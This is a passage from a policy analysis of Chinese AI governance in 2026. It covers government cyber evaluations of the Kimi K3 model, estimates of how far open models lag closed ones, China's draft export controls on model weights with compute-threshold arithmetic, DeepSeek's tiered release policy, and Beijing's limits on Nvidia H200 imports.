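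But officials find a risk acceptable when they think the benefits outweigh it. Webster's inference is about danger, so it doesn't establish whether they expect AI to decide the balance of power. They could think Kimi K3 is harmless and still believe that a later model will be decisive.

### What Kimi K3 could do

Four days before Kimi K3's weights were released, the British and American testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on two kinds of task.

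The first was ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

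The second was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

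The evaluators called these results preliminary. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, and the simulated network had no defenders or security software. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions of those models would help an attacker less.

The results mostly support Webster. K3 would add little to what a foreign intelligence service can already do to China. A criminal with few skills might gain more, and Chinese companies have badly defended networks too, so officials accepted some danger. That danger has probably grown since. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

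### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They take an open model's score and look for the date when closed models first did as well. American government testers have compared individual Chinese models with earlier American ones, in an assessment of GLM-5.2 by CAISI (2026) and in one that Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes. The British institute looked only at cyber skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest count comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

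| Source | Model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months, or 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months on cyber |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months on cyber |
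| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be training on public questions, deliberately or not, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap.

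The gap in cyber skills narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025, but AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps that two closed American models made in April 2026. Kimi K3's failure to reach arbitrary code execution suggests that they had not done so by July. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the overall gap could grow to nine months. Washington had made it harder for Chinese labs to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and American labs had become better at preventing distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Raschka's count about a week later did not yet show such a gap. He also found the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, so the best open models were still Chinese.

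The gap that officials thought they faced matters more for judging Beijing's beliefs than the true gap. They have heard quite different accounts of its size. Liang told investors that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said in January 2026 that the gap might not have narrowed at all. But founders who want money and chips have reason to sound worried. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at only about 3%, the lowest on record, so even the state's own newspaper did not put Chinese models ahead. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations have shown Chinese models months behind throughout the past year, despite constant talk of China catching up.

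### How much the releases reveal

If Chinese models were the best in the world, letting firms publish them would be strong evidence against the decisive view, because it would give China's rivals the same models.

Rivals gain much less from China's open models than they would if those models led the American ones. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computers to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the only country with enough of them, the United States, already has better models. American labs probably learn something from the designs, but they don't need the weights.

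Publishing models could suit even a government with the decisive view. Cheap Chinese models might reduce the revenue that American labs need for their next training runs, while developers abroad improve the Chinese models for free. But that government would also worry about showing rivals its engineers' best ideas, and it would want its labs to learn to keep secrets before they took the lead.

Kristy Loke goes further in the Asia Society collection. She thinks that by building its AI strategy around openness, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. She may be right about what China's leaders believe, but because China is a few months behind, they would have good reason to play down such a lead even if they thought it mattered.

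Because the Chinese models were several months behind, a government with the decisive view was perhaps three-quarters as likely to allow these releases as one with the infrastructure view. If the models had been ahead, it might have been only a tenth as likely. The releases are therefore slight evidence for the infrastructure view, and WAICO strengthens the case only a little. It would be much stronger evidence if a Chinese lab took a clear overall lead and Beijing still let it publish the weights.

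## What do the 2026 moves to control model exports change?

When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, no rule clearly obliged it to ask the commerce ministry first. Under rules the ministry drafted three months later, Moonshot would have needed a licence, though the ministry promises to grant licences automatically for open-source releases. The draft rules would give officials a clear legal way to stop a release. There is no public sign that officials have stopped one, but several companies have become more careful about what they publish.

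### The July consultations

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 8 July 2026) described a month of meetings between officials and technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the talks and the NDRC attended. According to two of the three unnamed sources, participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. The limits might apply only to future models. One source said officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

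The main claim is easier to trust now than in July. When the ministry released its draft in October, it said in published answers to reporters that it had consulted the leading companies beforehand. The two ideas that came from a single source remain unconfirmed.

Two of the sources also said that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and Anthropic limited it to selected American organisations, according to Shen (2026). The officials feared that Washington might use it against China.

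The obvious responses to an American cyber threat are to fix China's networks and to build an equivalent, which Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, has called for. Neither appears to require keeping Chinese models at home. Mythos probably affected export policy less directly, by showing officials what Chinese labs might soon offer to anyone with enough computers. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might decide, as the United States had, that such models were too dangerous to release.

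Washington had also set an example. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government relented on the public one. But Mythos was probably not the only trigger, because Beijing was also tightening its hold on AI companies for other reasons. In April the NDRC had ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, and in early June the government issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

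Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system in May, at a roundtable on open-source AI. According to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, developers of basic tools would only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay in China or remain unpublished. The October draft also has tiers, but it treats open frontier models much more leniently.

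### What Announcement No. 48 would ban or license

The commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. It proposes 40 additions to the export catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Six of the AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

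Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives a fuller list. The prohibitions would cover:

- AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- high-performance AI agents used in those same settings
- large models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data law
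- certain systems for checking whether AI-generated media is authentic.

None of these entries bans a model simply for being very capable, though the restrictions come closer to doing so. They cover large models, tools for finding software vulnerabilities, some AI and memory chip designs, and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. They also cover agents that plan tasks or use other software, and translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages.

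The most important restriction covers the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, the source code, the architecture, methods for efficient training, and key checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A model needs to meet only one of three tests to fall under it:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

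A separate restriction covers models trained on "important data", which the CAC broadly defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times combined this condition with the size and ranking tests, as if a model had to meet both, but the two law firms treat them as separate entries, which would catch more models. A company might therefore need a licence to send weights abroad even if the training data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes exceptions, including one for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Another applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the company takes security measures and the model doesn't reproduce the data, among other conditions.

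### Applying the three tests

A standard formula gives a rough figure for training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses to process each token. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the prediction takes about four more. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the threshold.

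Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is a more realistic case. Its name indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters, 95 billion of them active. Alibaba's token count isn't public, but training the model on the same 36 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold and close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 175 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training run, but that would have to multiply the total fivefold to reach the threshold.

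The model falls below the compute threshold but easily exceeds the size threshold, so Alibaba would need a licence to export its core technology. Only about 4% of the model's parameters are active at a time. This mixture-of-experts design lets labs that are short of chips build very large models with relatively little compute. ChinaTalk points out that the compute test understates such models' capabilities, which makes the size test more important for China. As of October, four Chinese models had exceeded the size threshold, including Kimi K3.

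The ranking test isn't needed to cover this Qwen model, but it could cover smaller ones. Z.ai has no model above two trillion parameters, yet Shen reported in July that the company's GLM-5.2 had placed in the global top three on leading benchmarks. With that ranking, Z.ai would need a licence to export the model's unpublished core technology.

The top-ten test also gives officials the most discretion. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and their rankings often disagree. According to ChinaTalk, a model could need a licence if it ranked in the top ten for any one of overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. A mediocre model could therefore need one because it was popular or unusually safe. The ministry's description of its controls as "precise" and "limited" fits a number like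 two trillion, but not the top-ten test.

Labs can avoid the size test by building slightly smaller models, but they want to build larger ones. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters. If a ten-trillion-parameter model also used 4% of its parameters at a time, it would reach the compute threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. The first test currently covers no Chinese model, but it could within a generation or two if Alibaba can get enough chips.

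### What would stay open

The ministry says the controls don't cover AI technology that is already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers. Anyone can therefore keep sharing Kimi K3's published weights, but Moonshot's private training code is still covered if it meets the other conditions.

Publishing a new model above the thresholds is a different case, because its weights aren't public until the lab releases them. For such releases the ministry proposes "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", which would let companies export more or less as soon as they reported it (基本实现“即报即出”). The automatic licence would cover only restricted technologies, so a lab would have no equivalent permission to publish a prohibited tool for writing malicious code.

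The difference between an automatic licence and an ordinary one could decide whether a release is practical. Under the ordinary procedure, as described in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), the exporter first asks provincial authorities for a letter of intent, which can take 30 working days. It may not hold substantive negotiations or sign a contract until the letter arrives. After signing, it applies for the permit, which can take another 15 working days, so the reviews alone could last nine weeks. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so a lab would lose much of its lead over competitors even if its release only moved from the automatic procedure to the ordinary one.

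The ministry also says that foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. Its test is whether the controlled technology itself moves from China to another country, and these customers never receive the weights. The table shows how this would work for the same restricted model.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
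| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls, though "lightweight" has no detailed definition |
| Chinese supplier installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Foreign customer receives unpublished weights to run itself | Export, normally with an ordinary licence |
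| Lab publishes new weights for anyone | Export, with an automatic licence available |

The exclusion of APIs gives Chinese labs a modest reason to sell access instead of publishing weights, even though the ministry says it wants to encourage open source. The exclusion also makes China's approach much more permissive than Washington's June order, which stopped foreigners from using certain American models at all.

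### What is already in force

Although the revised catalogue is still a draft, since 16 October exporters have had to register exports of the 40 listed technologies in advance. This requirement also covers exports that had begun by that date but weren't complete, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

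When registering, exporters must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The stated purpose of registration, which is separate from applying for permission, is to show officials what companies are exporting and to prevent possible risks.

ChinaTalk found no precedent for an interim register in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It thinks Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open-source releases, since a lab that uploads weights has no contract with the people who download them. Under the rule on foreign control, a future deal like the Manus one would need an export licence even if the company had already moved abroad.

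The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called the text a consultation draft in an analysis posted on 3 December, but its lawyers seem to have written the analysis while the comment period was open. The licensing rules, including the favourable terms for open source, could still change.

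### How companies responded

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first to register. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that both had registered without trouble and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in making the system look easy, and the post doesn't say which company did which. Still, it suggests that officials think publishing a model requires registration. Neither company had a model above two trillion parameters at the time, so they presumably registered because of the ranking test or another entry, or to be safe.

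By mid-November, companies were also changing the models themselves. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the newest version of its flagship Qwen without publishing the weights.

The draft gave them a reason to do this. A model that is poor at attacking networks is less likely to fall under the ban on malicious-code technology, so a lab that removes that ability can keep publishing. But labs also had reason to avoid bad publicity. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai had already carried out security reviews and warned organisations of vulnerabilities before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Alibaba had closed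 some of its top models before, so its latest decision is weak evidence of government pressure.

Reducing the offensive material in an open model's training data won't make the model safe. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called the method a good balance between cost and effectiveness but said it couldn't eliminate the risk. Someone with the weights can also train the model further and restore some of what the developer left out.

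DeepSeek went further on 3 December by publishing conditions under which it might withhold weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open models. DeepSeek can publish it after the standard checks.
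- **L2:** It equals or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones. DeepSeek must assess the threat further and get approval from its internal ethics committee, and it may release the model in stages.
- **L3:** It equals or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek must show that there is a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights. Otherwise it can delay the release, substitute another model or limit some abilities.

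DeepSeek will judge access through its website or API separately from downloads, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). It also plans to test models intended for download with its online service's protections switched off, which is sensible because those protections don't come with the weights. The policy doesn't close any existing model, and DeepSeek says it isn't abandoning open weights.

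These levels measure a model against its competitors, so a model's level can fall without the model becoming any safer. If an American lab releases something better at cyberattacks, a DeepSeek model could drop from L3 to L2. This makes some sense, since publishing a model adds less danger if attackers already have a better one. But the best closed models are often available only to selected customers, and an attacker may gain a lot from a slightly weaker model that anyone can download.

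DeepSeek also documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders will have trouble checking it. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which only about 31 (3.6%) had published safety test results. By comparison, DeepSeek's policy is a real change, even if the company judges its own compliance. Actualno attributes the policy directly to the shift in official thinking behind the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. That is plausible, but DeepSeek had enough reasons of its own to adopt the policy.

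### Does a place in the catalogue mean that AI is decisive?

The ministry calls the revision a routine part of managing technology trade. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance". He is right about the immediate registration duty, which is new, but adding a technology to the catalogue is routine. Before a July 2025 revision, the catalogue already listed 24 prohibited and 110 restricted technologies. That revision added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium, according to HK01's *商務部：限制出口電池正極材料製備等技術*.

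The other two industries in Announcement No. 48 make the listing even weaker evidence of belief in AGI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the solar industry faces the strictest controls of the three. They extend to production equipment, and solar gets none of the exemptions or easier licences that the other two industries receive. If strict controls showed that Beijing thought a technology would decide the balance of power, they would imply that it considers solar technology more important than frontier AI.

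Chinese commentators mostly explain the export controls as a way to keep valuable industries in China. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), does not want China's newest technologies "cherry-picked" by foreigners. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules led some funds to make Chinese start-ups leave the country. One AI video company closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team to the United States. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary, welcomes the listed technologies as bargaining chips against Washington.

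These motives fit leading-sector theory better than the decisive view, since a government that wants to profit from new industries will try to keep their know-how at home. The bargaining motive is more convincing for solar, where China leads the world, than for AI, where foreign customers could turn to American models. But American models usually cost more, so China's cheap open models give it some leverage.

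China used similar controls in August 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business. Chinese ministries restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology and some AI interface technology. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm to an American buyer. Officials could impose that requirement without believing that the algorithm would decide the balance of power. Both technologies were still in the catalogue of export restrictions in September 2026, according to the compliance guide *AI出海与出口管制* (2026).

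The recommendation entry is also so broad that it could apply to many ordinary internet companies. But by mid-2025 few companies had voluntarily applied and been formally reviewed, according to lawyers in *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025). They suspected that a company's fame, market share and influence on public opinion could affect whether officials took an interest. In practice, the entry seems to have given Beijing a power it could use when a particular deal mattered.

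Announcement No. 48 looks like the same approach applied to AI models. Beijing is claiming the power to stop exports without yet using it on a major open release. This would explain why the ministries wrote such a flexible ranking test and then promised automatic licences, and why DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly completed their releases within a week. It also fits Webster's account of officials waiting to see what goes wrong at the American labs, because they could then slow a Chinese release without writing a new law.

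The automatic licence could be a temporary concession while Chinese models trail the American ones, which would be more alarming, and nothing in the draft rules this out. But a government with the decisive view would also have had reason to put the strongest models in the prohibited category, at least those not yet released. The ministries instead reserved the prohibitions for cyber weapons, sensitive data and government systems, as a government worried about ordinary national security would.

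A government with the decisive view would almost certainly want a power like this. One with the infrastructure view might be three-quarters as likely to want it, given what Beijing does for batteries and solar panels, so the listing alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favour of the decisive view. The lenient terms favour the infrastructure view. If a government with the decisive view was about three-quarters as likely to offer them as one with the infrastructure view, the ratio for the draft as a whole is close to one. These numbers are rough, but only quite different ones would make the draft strong evidence of either belief.

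We would learn much more from a refusal to license a leading open model, especially if officials gave no safety reason. But outsiders might not hear about it, because the ministry has no public record of its licensing decisions, and a lab that was refused could describe the result as its own choice. An API-only release looks the same whether the ministry, the safety team or the shareholders wanted it. It would be more revealing if Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have all gained a lot from publishing their models, stopped doing so at about the same time.

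## Why has Beijing held back purchases of Nvidia chips?

Beijing has most likely held back purchases of Nvidia chips to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers, especially Huawei, and to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Chinese companies wanted the chips badly, and for most of 2026 Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell them some. Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else, so turning the chips away was probably a bigger sacrifice for China than publishing models or writing adoption plans.

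### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export rules in 2023. It does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of Nvidia's H200, but it has plenty of fast memory, so it suits inference (running a finished model) better than training. Washington stopped sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, so sales seemed likely to resume.

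On 31 July the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia, according to the CAC's own announcement, to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that might let someone track the chip or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

The evidence for the next steps is weaker because it comes from press reports that relied on unnamed people. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia had adapted for China, and to cancel their orders. If the reports are right, this was window guidance, the informal and usually unpublished instructions that Chinese regulators give to firms. The market regulator put pressure on Nvidia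 more openly that same month, when it announced a preliminary finding that the company had broken China's antimonopoly law.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). American bans had caused much of this decline before Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips.

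In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which can train large models and is therefore much more valuable than the H20 offered earlier. According to *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, published by Tom's Hardware, officials from the NDRC and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they would want and what for. Two unnamed sources told The Information that the officials were considering a cap on imports tied to purchases of domestic chips. In January 2026 The Information reported, again citing unnamed sources, that officials had told some companies to pause their H200 orders while the government decided what to do.

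By July, officials had reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA in November, says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Two of Reuters' sources said that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

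### How solid is the story?

No Chinese agency appears to have published an order against buying H200s, and the ministries did not answer Reuters' questions. But the evidence that Beijing restricted imports now includes named sources as well as unnamed officials. Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Companies can face serious penalties for misleading investors in such filings. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, also said that China had largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

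The size of the stockpile is much less certain, and the figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. That total covers every licensed product in the Hopper generation, including the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At $25,000 a chip, which is probably too low, it would pay for at most 96,000 H200s. Earlier quarters can't account for the other half a million, because an American official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the figure of 600,000 may be too high.

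The $2.4 billion doesn't measure what Beijing let in either, because a sale can count as revenue while the chips are still in a warehouse outside the mainland.

### Washington's part

The United States also limited this trade, and its decisions aren't evidence of what Beijing believes. Under a January 2026 rule, American officials began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of refusing them by default. According to Financial Express, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening procedures. The United States also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

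The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that Washington approved more than 879,000. According to Outlook India, these figures cover December 2025 to May 2026, and Tencent's share was 150,000 chips and Alibaba's 75,000. Beijing could only turn away chips that Washington had licensed, so it had no chance to refuse about three-quarters of what the companies requested. About ten Chinese companies had American clearance by May but had received no chips. Beijing may not have caused even these early delays, since the testing and screening could explain some of them.

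On 16 November Washington also restricted the renting of chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800, so about 750 of them reach the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number and says that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some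 American companies.

The next day Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason, but it had several that originated in the United States. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company US officials suspect of diverting chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the same day as the halt. Nvidia may have stopped because China wouldn't accept the chips, in which case Beijing contributed to the halt, but nobody at Nvidia has said so. Huang has since returned as chief executive, and he told Congress in December that he still opposed a ban on all chip sales to China, so shipments could resume.

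### What 600,000 chips could have done

An H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision that labs commonly use for training. In practice, a large training run uses perhaps 40% of this, because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the whole stockpile could have performed

600,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

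That is twenty times the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Beijing's draft export rules and a hundred times the estimated compute of the largest Chinese training runs. The table applies the same formula to smaller numbers of chips.

| Chips in one run | Where the number comes from | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of the draft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | Entire reported stockpile | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 21 |
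| 200,000 | Ceiling on approvals reported in July | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 7 |
| 67,000 | A third of the stockpile, split among three labs | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | What several companies each reportedly received | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.35 |

The top row is a generous upper bound on what Beijing gave up. No single company would have received all the chips. Running them together would have required more than 800 megawatts of power and a network fast enough to keep them working in step, and in early 2025 no Chinese company had built a cluster even a sixth as large. Companies would also have used many of the chips to serve customers or run experiments. The chips reached Hong Kong over some months, so they weren't all available at once. Beijing could also still let them in, which would make this a delay, though chips lose value as newer ones appear.

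A lab could exceed this figure by training for longer, or by using 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H200's speed. But these adjustments are small compared with the ones that lower it. The third row is a more realistic guess at the compute the purchases would have provided, and it would still give each of three labs about ten times the compute of the largest known Chinese training run.

The bottom row makes Beijing's approvals look less restrictive. A lab with 10,000 H200s could use more compute in 100 days than the largest known Chinese training run did. If Reuters' source is right, Beijing approved enough chips for the leading companies to continue at their present scale but not to move up to the next one.

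### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Domestic chips could replace only part of what Beijing turned away, though no reliable public count exists of how many AI chips China makes. In June 2025, while defending US export controls before Congress, the Commerce Department official in charge of them, Jeffrey Kessler, said Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg cited unnamed people as saying Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

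On paper, a 910C has about 80% of the speed of an H200, so if Huawei met the plan, its output for the year would equal 480,000 H200s. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. He may have been thinking of a newer Nvidia chip, but if the ratio applied to the H200, the year's output would equal only 150,000. The reported stockpile in Hong Kong would therefore equal between 15 months and four years of that planned output.

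Prices also suggest that Chinese factories can't meet demand. CNA reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by late October, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers wouldn't usually pay that much if they could get a good substitute from Huawei.

The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, another Reuters report, says the three companies ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards and total orders from China passed 6 million. American rules still allow this workstation card, which performs about as well as the RTX 6000D. The buyers wanted it mainly for inference, for which Beijing had asked them to prefer Chinese chips. Nvidia told partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, so some customers may have inflated their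 orders. Even so, the companies presumably wouldn't have tried to commit $35 billion if they thought Chinese chips would soon be good enough and plentiful, or if they were sure that Beijing would block the cards.

### Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services, and that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. According to Asia Society, Chinese labs now do most of their frontier training outside China, on Blackwell-class chips.

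A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* now offers some technical support for this. It found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether a lab rented the chips in Malaysia or bought them from a smuggler. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips.

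Beijing could refuse the H200 with much less harm to Chinese AI development because labs could rent Blackwell chips, which are newer and faster, abroad. A lab with a large rented cluster in Malaysia had less need for H200s in Shanghai. Officials could turn chips away at the border, knowing that the best-funded labs would keep training. The shortage would have done more harm to companies that could not rent abroad, perhaps because their data had to stay in China.

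The American rule of 16 November threatens to close this route. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China". China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing does seem to want the computing power, since it protested about losing access to American chips in Malaysia even while keeping others in a Hong Kong warehouse. The protest alone is weak evidence, though, because Beijing objects to nearly every American export control.

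### Four explanations

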